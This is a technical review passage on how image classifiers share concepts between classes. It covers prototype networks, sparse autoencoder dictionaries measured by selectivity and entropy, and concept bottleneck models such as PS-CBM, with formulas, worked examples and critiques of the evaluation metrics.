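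The ten highest-scoring prototypes also explain little of what ProtoPool does. When Davoodi and colleagues removed all the others, only 12% of its decisions on birds stayed the same. Even when they kept 100 of the 202 prototypes, only 39% did. A species' logit depends mainly on the prototypes in its own slots, which may not be the ones that score highest in the picture.

### Recent tests of consistency

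*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) compares ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and a newer method, PIP-Net, trained under the same conditions. ProtoPool had trouble finding meaningful shared prototypes for birds. In a typical bird picture, 168 of its 205 prototypes scored at least a tenth as high as the top one. It also had about one negative weight for every two positive ones on birds, compared with one for every nine on cars. A negative weight counts a part's presence against a class, so the network was partly relying on parts being absent, which ProtoPool is designed to avoid.

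Schlinge and colleagues suggest that cars are easier because parts such as tyres can be recognised by simple colours and shapes. ProtoPool's bird prototypes also covered more background than the other two methods' prototypes did. Leaves can appear behind many species, so they make a useful shared prototype, just as grass was a concept shared by rabbits and squirrels. These problems may be partly due to the training, since all three methods were less accurate than in their original papers.

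Individual prototypes often covered several parts of the bird in all three methods. ProtoPNet doesn't share prototypes between species, so sharing can't be the only cause. Purity scores also suggest that prototypes mix parts with or without sharing. *ProtoQuant* (2026) defines purity as the fraction of a prototype's ten best-matching patches that show the same labelled part. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) reports purity on birds of 0.44 for ProtoPNet, 0.43 for ProtoPShare and 0.35 for ProtoPool.

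PIP-Net reaches 0.92 with a ConvNeXt-Tiny network and 0.63 with ResNet-50, even though its classes also share prototypes. It first learns, without class labels, to assign two altered versions of the same patch to the same prototype. It then learns which prototypes belong to which classes.

High purity still doesn't show that a prototype means the same thing in each class, because the ten best patches could all come from one species. Consistency, another common measure, has a similar gap because, as *OPAL* (2026) describes it, it measures only whether a prototype matches the same part across pictures of its assigned class. Schlinge and colleagues count parts across the whole test set but don't separate differences between classes from differences within one. A direct test could use CUB's labelled part positions to check whether the best-matching patches from each class that uses a prototype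 all show the same part.

Even then, as Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Prototype Learning*, a patch's activations can depend on pixels outside it, so an "eye" prototype may also respond to the rest of the head. Researchers can test this by changing the surrounding pixels and measuring how much the score falls, but such tests are rare. Of the 101 medical imaging papers that Le and colleagues analysed closely, 26 explained predictions by parts or cases, and only four tested whether the explanations were faithful.

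Michalski and colleagues correct mixed prototypes by splitting them, whereas ProtoPShare merges prototypes. A user or a program sorts some of a prototype's patches into two groups, such as throats and heads. The method then copies the prototype, trains each copy on one group and refits the weights that connect the copies to the classes. On birds, splitting raised the purity of the affected prototypes from 0.84 to 0.90. If one species had used the original prototype for its throat and another for its head, each could now have its own.

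## Counting the classes that share a concept, with sparse autoencoders

ProtoPool gives every class the same number of prototype slots, so its designers partly decide in advance how much the classes share. Researchers can also count the classes that each detector in an existing network responds to. They first did this for single neurons, the units that make up a layer.

### Class selectivity

A common measure of a neuron's class selectivity compares the class that activates it most with all the others:

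selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r).

Here m is the neuron's average activation for its strongest class, and r is its average activation over the remaining classes. The result is 1 if only one class activates the neuron and 0 if all classes activate it equally.

Selectivity is a poor measure of how many classes share a concept. In the five-animal table, a neuron that activates at 1 for zebras and tigers and 0 for the other three animals has r = 0.25 and a selectivity of 0.6. A neuron that activates at 1 for zebras and 0.25 for each of the other four also has a selectivity of 0.6. When there are many classes, sharing a concept among a few of them hardly lowers selectivity. If ten out of 1,000 classes activate a neuron equally and the rest don't activate it, its selectivity is still 0.98.

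Researchers have disagreed about whether networks need selective neurons. In 2018, Bolei Zhou and colleagues removed neurons one at a time from trained image classifiers. Overall accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on particular classes fell sharply, and a neuron's selectivity helped predict the damage to individual classes. In 2020, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos found that penalizing selectivity during training raised accuracy by more than 2% for one network trained on a 200-class version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy. Rewarding selectivity made their networks less accurate.

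Both results can hold, because a network can learn to work without selective neurons during training but can't adjust when a neuron is removed afterwards. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network outputs "zebra" if the first is more active than the second and "horse" if it is less active. In one network, zebras produce activations of (1, 0) and horses (0, 1), so both neurons have a selectivity of 1. In another, zebras produce (3, 2) and horses (2, 3), so selectivity is only 0.2. The difference between the neurons is 1 for zebras and −1 for horses in both networks, so the two networks classify equally well. But removing the second neuron from the first network changes the activations for horses to (0, 0), and the network can no longer recognise them.

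Overall accuracy also hides damage to a single class. A network that starts misclassifying every picture of one ImageNet class loses at most 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy.

In the less selective network, neither neuron detects zebras by itself, but a direction across the two does. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* that real neurons also often respond to several unrelated concepts. Counting the classes that activate each neuron can therefore miss concepts the network detects, so researchers have looked for directions that work better for this count.

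### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction in the layer's activations, and there are usually many more entries than units. Olson and colleagues give the basic version as

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The encoder turns the activations x into a list of scores z, one for each entry, and ReLU replaces negative scores with 0. The decoder multiplies each entry by its score and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus λ times the sum of the scores. A larger λ leaves fewer entries active. Another version, TopK, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to 0.

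For example, suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary has the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) equal both 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) and 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The scores add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the reconstruction with a single entry.

The autoencoder learns its dictionary from pictures of all the classes, without using the class labels. One entry can therefore represent the stripes of both zebras and tigers, unlike ACE's clusters. As with other automatic methods, an entry might not match a concept. People or language models usually name an entry by looking at the pictures that score highest on it. Developers can build a concept bottleneck model on these scores, as in DN-CBM.

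### Measuring sharing with entropy

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, put a sparse autoencoder inside an ImageNet classifier and pass only its reconstruction to the later layers, so the logits depend only on the scores of the autoencoder's dictionary entries. The dictionaries have 8,192 or 16,384 entries, and in most layers at most 16 or 32 are active at each image position. Accuracy fell by less than 3% compared with the same networks without the autoencoder.

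To measure how widely classes share an entry, they use concept-label entropy, which they credit to earlier work by Hyesu Lim and colleagues. For each class l, the program adds up the entry's activation over that class's pictures and divides by the total for all pictures. If p(l) is the resulting share, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(l) log p(l).

The entropy H is 0 if one class accounts for all of the activation, and log(1000), or about 6.9, if 1,000 classes share it equally. Raising e to the power of H gives the number of classes that would produce the same entropy if they shared the activation equally.

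| How the activation is divided | Entropy | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Zebra 90%, tiger 10% | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| Zebra 50%, tiger 50% | 0.69 | 2 |
| Zebra 93.5%, the rest spread evenly over 999 classes | 0.69 | 2 |
| 1,000 classes equally | 6.9 | 1,000 |

Entropy distinguishes the two neurons with the same selectivity of 0.6. The one that responds only to zebras and tigers has an entropy of 0.69, and the one that also responds weakly to the other four animals has 1.39, equivalent to four classes. But a zebra detector with weak false alarms on everything else can also have an entropy of 0.69, as the fourth row shows, so that value doesn't show that exactly two classes have a concept. Filling in a class-concept table still requires each class's share, or a threshold for counting a concept as present.

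Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that a larger proportion of entries were widely shared in an earlier block of layers in the convolutional network DenseNet-121 than in its last block. Even the last blocks of DenseNet-121 and of a transformer contained both narrow and widely shared entries. The narrow ones included "fox head", which only two classes had, so its entropy can't exceed 0.69. The widely shared ones included "fur", "white shirt" and "animal eyes", which appeared in many species. Networks trained on CUB had entries for heads, beaks and legs that several species shared, and many entries for backgrounds such as branches and water.

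A few entries in the earlier layers were active in every picture. Removing them reduced accuracy sharply, probably because they represent an average that every reconstruction needs. If such an entry is about equally strong in all classes, its entropy is close to the maximum, but it can't help tell the classes apart. High entropy alone therefore doesn't show that only some classes share a concept.

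FaCT can also show what a shared entry contributes to two competing classes. It uses a B-cos network, which has no constant terms and in which the contributions of all the entries add up exactly to each logit. When the network misclassified a basketball picture as volleyball, four of the entries contributed to both logits: a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. An older method that finds concepts separately for each class found similar concepts, such as the floor, once for basketball and again for volleyball, but did not link them.

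A shared entry favours the class whose logit it raises more. But Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report each contribution as a percentage of the total positive contribution to a class's logit. Because the two classes have different totals, subtracting one percentage from the other doesn't show which class the entry favours.

Two other entries each contributed to only one of the two logits. When the researchers named the entries with CLIP-Dissect, the best matches for these two were "volleyball" and "basketball", the names of the classes, so these entries may just be class detectors.

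### Target, context and bias concepts (ConceptScope)

Entropy doesn't show whether a class needs a concept or merely appears with it in photographs. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) sort each class's concepts by this distinction. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 entries on CLIP's activations for ImageNet pictures. They dropped entries that never fired strongly or that fired in too many pictures, which left 3,103. GPT-4o named these from their top five pictures, for about $7 in total.

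A target concept is one that people or programs need in order to recognise a class, such as a sea turtle's shell. Every other concept is a context concept. A context concept that is unusually strong in the class's pictures is also a bias concept. For the leatherback sea turtle, the beach is a bias concept, because about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of this turtle show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater.

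To tell target from context, the program covers up the region where a concept appears, then covers up everything else. It compares how well CLIP matches each version of the picture, x, to the class's name:

necessity = match(x) / match(x without the concept)

sufficiency = match(concept alone) / match(x).

For a picture of a freight car, the score for matching the name was 0.25 with the whole picture, 0.20 without the "freight train" region, and 0.27 with that region alone, which gives a necessity of 1.25 and a sufficiency of 1.08. Covering the railroad tracks hardly changed the score, and the tracks alone scored lower than the whole picture.

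The program averages each measure over 128 pictures of the class and takes the mean of the two results as the concept's alignment score. A concept becomes a target concept if its score reaches a cut-off, which is either the average score of the class's concepts or one standard deviation above it, depending on the dataset. When the cut-off is the average, every class gets at least one target concept, even if none of its concepts identifies it well. Context concepts become bias concepts if their average activation is at least one standard deviation above the mean.

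Choi and Lim define target concepts as distinctive, but the alignment score, like a TCAV score, involves only one class, so stripes could be a target concept for both zebra and tiger. The cut-off for bias concepts also uses only one class's pictures, so a blue sky that is equally common in 20 classes could be a bias concept for all 20.

To test part of the procedure, Choi and Lim used training pictures to pick the best entry for each label in six datasets, whose labels cover objects, textures, backgrounds, faces, emotions and actions. On new pictures, these entries had an average F1 score of 0.72, compared with 0.58 and 0.43 for two methods that generate captions and check them for the concept.

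They also used datasets with known biases, such as NICO++, in which mammals mostly appear with rocks and birds with grass. For each bias, they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring pictures showed it. The share was 73–74% on NICO++, compared with 60–67% for the best of three other methods. On two easier datasets, their method reached 100%.

The sorting depends on CLIP, which could mistake a common background for part of the class. To test this, Choi and Lim pasted 100 albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP matched the ocean pictures to "albatross" more strongly than the forest pictures, at 0.281 compared with 0.252. But in the ocean pictures, the alignment score was only 0.83 for "ocean", compared with 1.05 for "seabird", so the ocean still counted as context. Three versions of CLIP also agreed closely on the sorting, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.875, where 1 is perfect agreement.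 This doesn't show that people would sort the concepts the same way, since all three versions could make the same mistakes.

The accuracy of other classifiers gives some indirect support for this sorting into target and bias concepts. Choi and Lim divided ImageNet's test images by whether the target and bias concepts were strong or weak for the class, then tested 34 classifiers. Accuracy was generally highest when both were strong, lower when only the target concepts were strong, lower again when only the bias concepts were, and lowest when both were weak. Weak target concepts thus reduced accuracy more than weak bias concepts did, as one would expect if the sorting is right.

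### Do shared entries match superclasses?

If an entry fires for several classes, those classes may form a superclass, such as "dog" for beagle and foxhound. Olson and colleagues tested this with WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its classes. They trained autoencoders on all 40 layers of DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. For each entry, they found the smallest WordNet category that contains every class the entry fires for. The entry's coverage is the share of ImageNet classes in that category that the entry fires for.

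For example, an entry that fires for nine of the ten classes in a category has a coverage of 90%. Adding one unrelated class can greatly reduce coverage. If an entry fires for all ten classes in a category of fish and also for spoons, the smallest category that contains both may include nearly all of ImageNet, and coverage falls from 100% to about 1%.

Of the 491,520 entries, 479 had a coverage above 99%, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the network's own 61,440 units. An entry that fires for only one class also has a coverage of 100%, so the clearest evidence is the 90 entries in layer 36 that fired for several classes and covered their category completely. These categories included sharks and rays, whales, woodwind instruments and warships. The autoencoder had no access to WordNet or to class labels, so these matches are unlikely to be chance, but the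 90 entries are less than 1% of the layer's 12,288.

An entry with low coverage can still be useful. An entry for stripes that fires for zebras, tigers and a few fish would score close to 0, because no WordNet category consists of striped things, but it could separate zebras from horses. A "whale" entry, by contrast, can't distinguish between whale classes. To find concepts like stripes, researchers would need to compare the exact sets of classes that have each concept, as a concept lattice does, rather than only check them against a taxonomy.

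### When a specific entry replaces a general one

Dictionary entries can also form hierarchies. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) link a general entry to a specific one if the general entry is usually active whenever the specific one is. On CLIP's activations, a standard TopK autoencoder gave a graph of about 2,100 entries, roughly a third of its dictionary. Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. A variant trained with several degrees of sparsity at once produced hierarchies with up to five or six levels. In one of them, "birds" led to "chickens", and "chickens" led to roosters, hens and eggs.

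Absorption, in which a specific entry replaces a general one, can also make concepts look less shared than they are. Suppose the striped classes are zebras and tigers, and the dictionary has one entry for stripes and another for zebra stripes. Because the loss penalises every active entry, the autoencoder may use only "zebra stripes" for zebras and leave "stripes" at 0. A table of these scores would then show stripes as exclusive to tigers, although the network detects stripes on both animals.

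Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form of absorption, in which both entries are active but a strong specific entry weakens the general one. This lowers the general entry's share for some classes, which distorts its entropy even if a yes/no table stays correct. Autoencoder variants that reduced complete absorption still had the milder form. Building the hierarchy into the autoencoder made general and specific entries fire together more often, but the entries meant to be specific were usually no more specific than the general ones.

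Grandien and colleagues measure how specific an entry is by the similarity among the pictures that activate it, which they call the monosemanticity score. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found that a dictionary's average score barely differed between trained and untrained autoencoders. The score might still rank entries correctly within one dictionary, but it is weak evidence that they are meaningful.

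Some shared entries reflect words more than appearance. One general entry covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables, presumably because CLIP learned from captions that used the word "pool" for both swimming and billiards. A classifier could use such an entry, but people would struggle to describe a visible feature that billiards tables and ponds share.

### Do entries match human labels?

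Klotz and colleagues compared entries with CUB's 312 bird attributes and COCO's 80 object labels. They counted an entry as present whenever its score was above 0. For each attribute or object label, a program picked the entry that best fitted the labelled pictures, then added others to cover the pictures the first had missed. Groups of up to three entries fitted the labels better than single entries. When the program could use up to 20 entries, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer.

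So one human concept often corresponds to several entries. An attribute like "yellow throat" may have no column of its own in a table of entries, and counting the classes that share one of its entries won't show how many species have a yellow throat. On birds, the groups also matched the labels much less well than linear separators trained on those labels did, so the network's activations contain information about the attributes that the entries don't isolate.

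The matching method may be partly responsible, because it counts an attribute as present if any entry in the group is active. It can join "yellow throat on finches" and "yellow throat on warblers", but it can't combine "yellow" with "throat", because a group containing those two entries would also match a bird with a yellow wing.

Like a concept vector, an entry can fit a label such as "spotted breast" by detecting something else that the same species share. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one labelled feature. They kept 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, such as one with a plain breast and one with a spotted breast. They also kept 2,534 pairs of scenes, with one kind of object removed from one picture in each pair. They estimate from a blind check that about 10% of the bird edits they hadn't inspected individually were faulty.

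Their score for a bird pair rises when the entries for the new feature switch on and when those for the old feature switch off. It was close to 0 for untrained autoencoders and clearly higher for trained ones, so some entries respond to the features themselves. But with TopK autoencoders on birds, larger dictionaries matched the labels better and responded to the edits much less well, so part of the better match must have come from things that accompany a feature, such as the species.

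Klotz and colleagues tested dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries and recommend a moderate size within that range. FaCT and ConceptScope used much larger dictionaries but trained them on ImageNet, which has far more pictures and classes than CUB, so the best size may be different there.

### Does retraining find the same entries?

A sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, so training it again on the same data can produce a different dictionary. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained each of seven methods three times on four networks and matched the entries between runs. For CLIP, only about 4,000 of a standard autoencoder's 12,288 entries had an average cosine similarity above 0.7 to their matches in the other two runs. If someone counts the classes that share one of the other 8,000 or so entries, a retrained autoencoder may have no similar entry to check the count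 against.

They trace part of the problem to the encoder, which must compute all the scores in one step. In the two-unit example, an encoder that multiplies the activations (3, 4) by each entry gives scores of 3, 4 and 5. Reconstructing the activations from these scores gives (6, 8), twice the correct values, because the entries overlap. A trained encoder corrects much of this error, but its scores are often still not the best ones for a given picture.

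The paper's own method, ConSDL, has no encoder and instead searches for the best scores for each picture separately. It also penalises very similar entries that are active together. About 9,000 of its 12,288 entries for CLIP were consistent. Without the penalty, 5,564 entries were duplicates, compared with one when it was included. Duplicates would lengthen a class signature without helping to distinguish classes.

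Consistent entries can still be wrong, so Choi and colleagues also tested the methods on artificial activations made from a known dictionary. Methods that gave more consistent entries also recovered the true ones better, with a correlation of 0.90. With real activations, the gain in predicting human labels was smaller. Using the single best entry for each label, ConSDL had an average precision of 0.52 for CLIP, compared with 0.48 for the standard autoencoder, and the two were about equal for DINOv2.

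Some results are stable even when many individual entries aren't. ConceptScope's F1 score varied by only about 0.01 across four training runs, perhaps because each run produced a good entry for most of the labelled concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared dictionaries trained with different limits on the number of active entries and found stability scores of 0.76 for an earlier layer and 0.70 for the last layer.

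The same network can also appear to share more or fewer concepts between its classes depending on the size of the dictionary. With 3,072 entries, ConSDL had a single entry for golden retrievers, but with 12,288 it had six corresponding entries, for features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. The single entry would look almost exclusive to one ImageNet class, while an entry for tails might also fire for other dogs. Splitting can also reduce sharing, if an entry for stripes becomes one for zebra stripes and one for tiger stripes.

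## Named concepts assigned to some of the classes (PS-CBM)

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary entries first, and a person or program names them afterwards. Many recent concept bottleneck models start with the names. Their developers get the names from a language model, as ConEx's do, and then train a detector for each one. But the language model describes one class at a time, and it may list "a tail" for dogs, horses and airplanes. The developers then have to decide whether to treat "a tail" as one shared concept or three separate ones.

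### Separate lists and shared pools

*Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides most earlier models into two groups. Models such as LaBo and VLG-CBM keep a separate concept list for each class, so "a tail" appears several times as if it were several concepts. Models such as LF-CBM and DN-CBM put every concept into one pool. This reduces duplication, but each class's logit can then depend on every concept, including irrelevant ones such as hooves for airplanes.

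That isn't always a fault. For example, a classifier can recognise the cougar in the five-animal table only by treating stripes, hooves and manes as evidence against it. But a class's logit may also depend on something that merely appears alongside the class. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space*, give the example of recognising a tiger by the jungle.

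They compare two ways to compute a class's logit:

class-shared: logit(y) = w(y) · s

class-specific: logit(y) = w(y) · s(y)

Here s contains the scores of all the concepts, s(y) contains only the scores of class y's own concepts, and w(y) contains the class's weights. Their own model is class-specific and uses a common list of attributes, such as colour and shape. A language model describes each class on each attribute. For pattern, the description might be "black stripes on orange" for the tiger and "plain tan" for the cougar. The list has 37 attributes for the birds in CUB and 55 for ImageNet. Adding a class requires only descriptions of it, and the program reuses weights from existing classes with similar names.

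This keeps "jungle" out of the tiger's list, but it also removes the column for stripes. The zebra's "black and white stripes" and the tiger's "black stripes on orange" are separate descriptions, so nothing in the model records that the two animals share anything.

Even with a clean list of concepts, a detector may also respond to something other than its concept. For each attribute, Zhang and colleagues train the model to score the true class's description above every other class's. If two birds have the same eyes but the language model words their eye descriptions differently, the model can score the right description higher only by using information from elsewhere in the picture.

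### How PS-CBM shares concepts

Zhao and colleagues' PS-CBM assigns each concept to one or more classes. To build the first list of concepts, a program picks a few varied pictures of each class. It usually starts with a random picture and keeps adding the one least like those already chosen. GPT-4o receives these pictures with a text prompt and lists the concepts it finds. This step runs twice per class to reduce randomness.

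The program then uses CLIP to compute A(i, j), the similarity between picture i and the name of concept j. It keeps a concept only if the four best-matching pictures of its class have an average similarity above 0.20.

To find duplicates, the program compares how two concepts score across all the pictures, much as ProtoPShare compares prototypes:

Q(i, j) = (aᵢ · aⱼ) / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖aⱼ‖),

where aᵢ lists concept i's similarity to every picture. The program keeps the concept with the most near-duplicates, deletes those duplicates, and repeats this with the concepts that remain. The survivor inherits all their classes. If "hooves" came from the horse's list and absorbs "hoofed feet" from the deer's, it now belongs to both animals.

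Zhao and colleagues merge concepts only if Q exceeds a threshold between 0.9996 and 0.9999. This is less strict than it looks, because CLIP's similarities vary little. Suppose "tail" scores 0.22, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.18 on four pictures, and "hooves" scores 0.22, 0.18, 0.22 and 0.18. Knowing one score doesn't help predict the other, yet Q is 0.990.

After merging, the program keeps at most K exclusive concepts per class. It then labels each training picture i with a 1 for concept j if the picture's class is in the concept's set and A(i, j) is above 0.20, and with a 0 otherwise. A concept layer learns to predict these labels from the activations of a frozen network. A linear classifier then learns to predict the class from the concept scores, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero.

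On CIFAR-10 with K = 1, the assigned concepts look sensible. Deer and horses share hooves and a long neck, while cars and trucks share headlights and side mirrors. Only birds have a beak, and only airplanes have horizontal stabilizers.

### Results on eleven datasets

Zhao and colleagues tested PS-CBM on eleven datasets of images, including aircraft, birds, food, skin tumours and satellite pictures. They compared it with eight other concept bottleneck models and a linear probe, which predicts the class directly from CLIP's activations without using concepts. PS-CBM was the most accurate on every dataset. The table shows their average results for each dataset. CEA is a score that combines accuracy with the number of concepts.

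| Model | Concepts | Average number of concepts | Average accuracy | Average CEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | Separate lists | 7,900 | 75.1% | 51.6 |
| V2C-CBM | Separate lists | 7,500 | 74.1% | 51.1 |
| VLG-CBM | Separate lists | 732 | 75.8% | 56.8 |
| DN-CBM | One pool | 8,192 | 76.3% | 51.0 |
| DCBM | One pool | 2,048 | 70.6% | 49.1 |
| LM4CV | One pool | 873 | 72.2% | 54.1 |
| LF-CBM | One pool | 718 | 72.2% | 54.4 |
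| Res-CBM | One pool | 291 | 71.8% | 54.2 |
| PS-CBM | Partly shared | 545 | 78.4% | 59.0 |
| Linear probe | None | – | 76.3% | – |

Some of these averages differ from the ones Zhao and colleagues report, though PS-CBM ranks first in both sets. For example, they give LaBo 72.8%, but its eleven results average 75.1%.

The models in the table differ in many ways besides sharing. Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer test by changing only the sharing within PS-CBM. Partial sharing gave better accuracy and CEA than separate lists or one pool. Accuracy rose sharply when they allowed each class one exclusive concept instead of none, and levelled off after two. CEA was highest with one.

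If PS-CBM's concept layer is linear, as in most such models, the linear probe could in principle have matched PS-CBM, because two linear layers in a row can compute only what a single one can. In that case, PS-CBM's lead over the probe must come from training, perhaps because the concept labels bring in information from a second CLIP network.

PS-CBM's lead over the linear probe also depends on the setting. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include some of PS-CBM's developers, repeated the comparison with a larger CLIP network and a different selection of datasets. PS-CBM beat the linear probe on two of the eight datasets, tied on two and lost on four. On CUB, PS-CBM reached 82.0% and the probe 84.4%.

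Zhao and colleagues also report that PS-CBM's concepts match the pictures better than those of four other models. However, they measure the match with CLIP, which PS-CBM also uses to discard poorly matching concepts, so the test favors PS-CBM. Still, PS-CBM's concept names describe visible things more often than DN-CBM's do. For example, DN-CBM's explanation of one bird includes "Worcestershire" and "Alexa".

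### Discounting accuracy for the number of concepts

CEA, or concept-efficient accuracy, lowers a model's accuracy according to how many concepts it has beyond the theoretical minimum:

CEA = accuracy / (logₖ m)^β.

Here m is the number of concepts and k is the minimum number from the first section (log₂ of the number of classes, rounded up). A model with exactly k concepts has logₖ m = 1, so its CEA equals its accuracy. The logarithm is 2 with k² concepts and 3 with k³. β controls how strongly the logarithm affects CEA, and Zhao and colleagues set it to 0.25.

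For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, k is 4. DN-CBM has 8,192 concepts, which is 4 to the power 6.5. Raising 6.5 to the power 0.25 gives about 1.60, and dividing DN-CBM's accuracy of 88.2% by this gives a CEA of 55.2. PS-CBM has an accuracy of 89.8% and a CEA of 68.5, which implies about 60 concepts. Almost all of the difference in CEA comes from the number of concepts, since DN-CBM would score only 56.2 even with PS-CBM's accuracy.

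The formula is undefined for two classes, because k is then 1 and logarithms to base 1 don't exist. The minimum also assumes yes/no concepts, but these models pass graded scores to the classifier. A few graded scores can separate many classes. CEA counts the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't measure how many concepts a person must read to understand one prediction. It also penalises extra columns even when they help correct detector errors.

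### Why random words can work as concepts

Zhao and colleagues also argue that a small vocabulary reduces the risk of leakage. They cite *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023), in which Yan, Wang and colleagues replaced a language model's bird descriptions with random phrases of one to five English words. CLIP scored each picture against each phrase, and a linear classifier predicted the species from the scores. With 512 phrases, the random ones worked as well as the descriptions. Using 256 made little difference, but with 64 the accuracy of random phrases fell sharply.

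Random phrases work because each phrase's score is a different weighted sum of the same activations. Suppose CLIP describes a picture by two numbers, 3 and 4. If the score for "pizza" is their sum, 7, and the score for "violin" is the first minus the second, −1, then half the sum of the scores is 3 and half their difference is 4. A classifier can therefore recover both numbers even if the picture shows neither a pizza nor a violin. With as many phrases as activations, it can usually recover all the activations. Phrases like "red wings" and "yellow wings" do better than random phrases when there are few of them, but worse when there are many, because CLIP gives them nearly the same weights and their scores are largely redundant.

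Yan, Wang and colleagues' method, LM4CV, selects a small set of useful descriptions. It learns a chosen number of directions that separate the classes, then replaces each with the nearest description from a language model. On CUB, accuracy was 60.3% with 32 descriptions. It was 48.6% with 16, about the same as for a classifier using all 312 of the dataset's human-labelled attributes, and 31.7% with eight, the theoretical minimum needed to tell 200 species apart.

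Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a version of the random-word result. Take any linear classifier with weights w on a network's d activations, and let a new classifier see only k random weighted sums of those activations. On average, the best new classifier reproduces the old one's output with a squared error of at most

λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d,

where λ is the activations' largest variance in any direction. With 512 activations, 256 random "concepts" halve the bound and 512 reduce it to zero. High accuracy with a large vocabulary is therefore no evidence that the concepts mean anything.

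One proposal is to limit how many concepts each class can use, measured by the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero weights per class. The table shows accuracy with an NEC of 5. The random layer has 512 to 4,096 untrained units, depending on the dataset.

| Dataset and network | Random layer | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
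| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 trained on birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |

The limit on concepts per class works fairly well with CLIP on CUB, where random units reach only 25.4%. It works badly with the network trained on birds, where random units beat LF-CBM by 15 percentage points. That network already separates the species, and the five most useful of 512 random directions can be chosen for each one. The limit therefore doesn't restrict how much each concept can reveal.

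The limit does make explanations more faithful to the model's predictions. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each class, only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed. The same deletion changed 49% of predictions for LF-CBM, 81% for LaBo and 98% for LM4CV, which were trained without such a limit. A list of those models' top five concepts would leave out much of what determined their predictions.

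### Absences that come from the labelling rule

Even a single concept can reveal the class if its labels depend on the class. In PS-CBM, a picture can be labeled with a concept only if its class is in the concept's set. Suppose GPT-4o lists stripes for zebras but not for tigers. Every tiger picture then gets a 0 for stripes, however high its CLIP similarity. The detector is trained to reject tigers, and the class-concept table shows stripes as exclusive to zebras. Merging can repair the omission only if the tiger's list has a similar concept, such as "striped coat", and the two concepts score almost identically across the pictures.

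The rule uses CLIP to check whether a picture of a zebra shows stripes, but it doesn't check whether a picture of a tiger lacks them. A 1 in PS-CBM's class-concept table therefore has some support from pictures, while a 0 may only mean that the language model didn't mention the concept.

VLG-CBM has a similar rule. It uses an object detector to check each training picture only for the concepts listed for that picture's class. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested the rule's effect by replacing the bird concepts with phrases like "bird pizza" and leaving the rule unchanged. The model came close to the original network's accuracy of 76.7% with only one or two concepts contributing to each prediction. If the detector reports "bird pizza" only in pictures of one species, the model can learn to predict the phrase by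 recognizing that species.

They then ran the detector for every concept on every picture. Accuracy dropped substantially with both random and real names, though real names did slightly better when predictions used few concepts. VLG-CBM's high accuracy with few concepts therefore came largely from its labelling rule.

PS-CBM's exclusive concepts have the same weakness. A shared concept reveals less about an image's class on its own, but it can have this weakness too. In the five-animal table, a model could learn "zebra or tiger", "zebra or horse" and "zebra, horse or lion" under the labels stripes, hooves and mane. It would identify all five animals without detecting any of these features. Having few concepts doesn't prevent this, so a random-word test would be a better check on PS-CBM than counting its concepts.

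Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that which classes a concept is assigned to matters more than which individual pictures are labeled with it. Lowering the similarity threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 left the number of concepts at 548 and average accuracy at about 76%. Few pictures of a concept's assigned classes probably scored below 0.15, so at these settings nearly every picture of a class had the same concept labels. Yet accuracy was only about two percentage points below its best.

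Yan, Feng and colleagues trained their model, EA-CBM, on PS-CBM's class-level lists for Flower102, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. It predicted the concepts with a mean average precision of 99.5% and classified 99.3% of the pictures correctly. As with CUB's class-level labels, the high precision on concepts doesn't show that the model detects the features themselves. For Flower102 and the food dataset Food101, the lists mark an average concept as present in about 1% of pictures. Each dataset has about 100 classes, so that is roughly one class per concept, which means the classes share few of the listed concepts.

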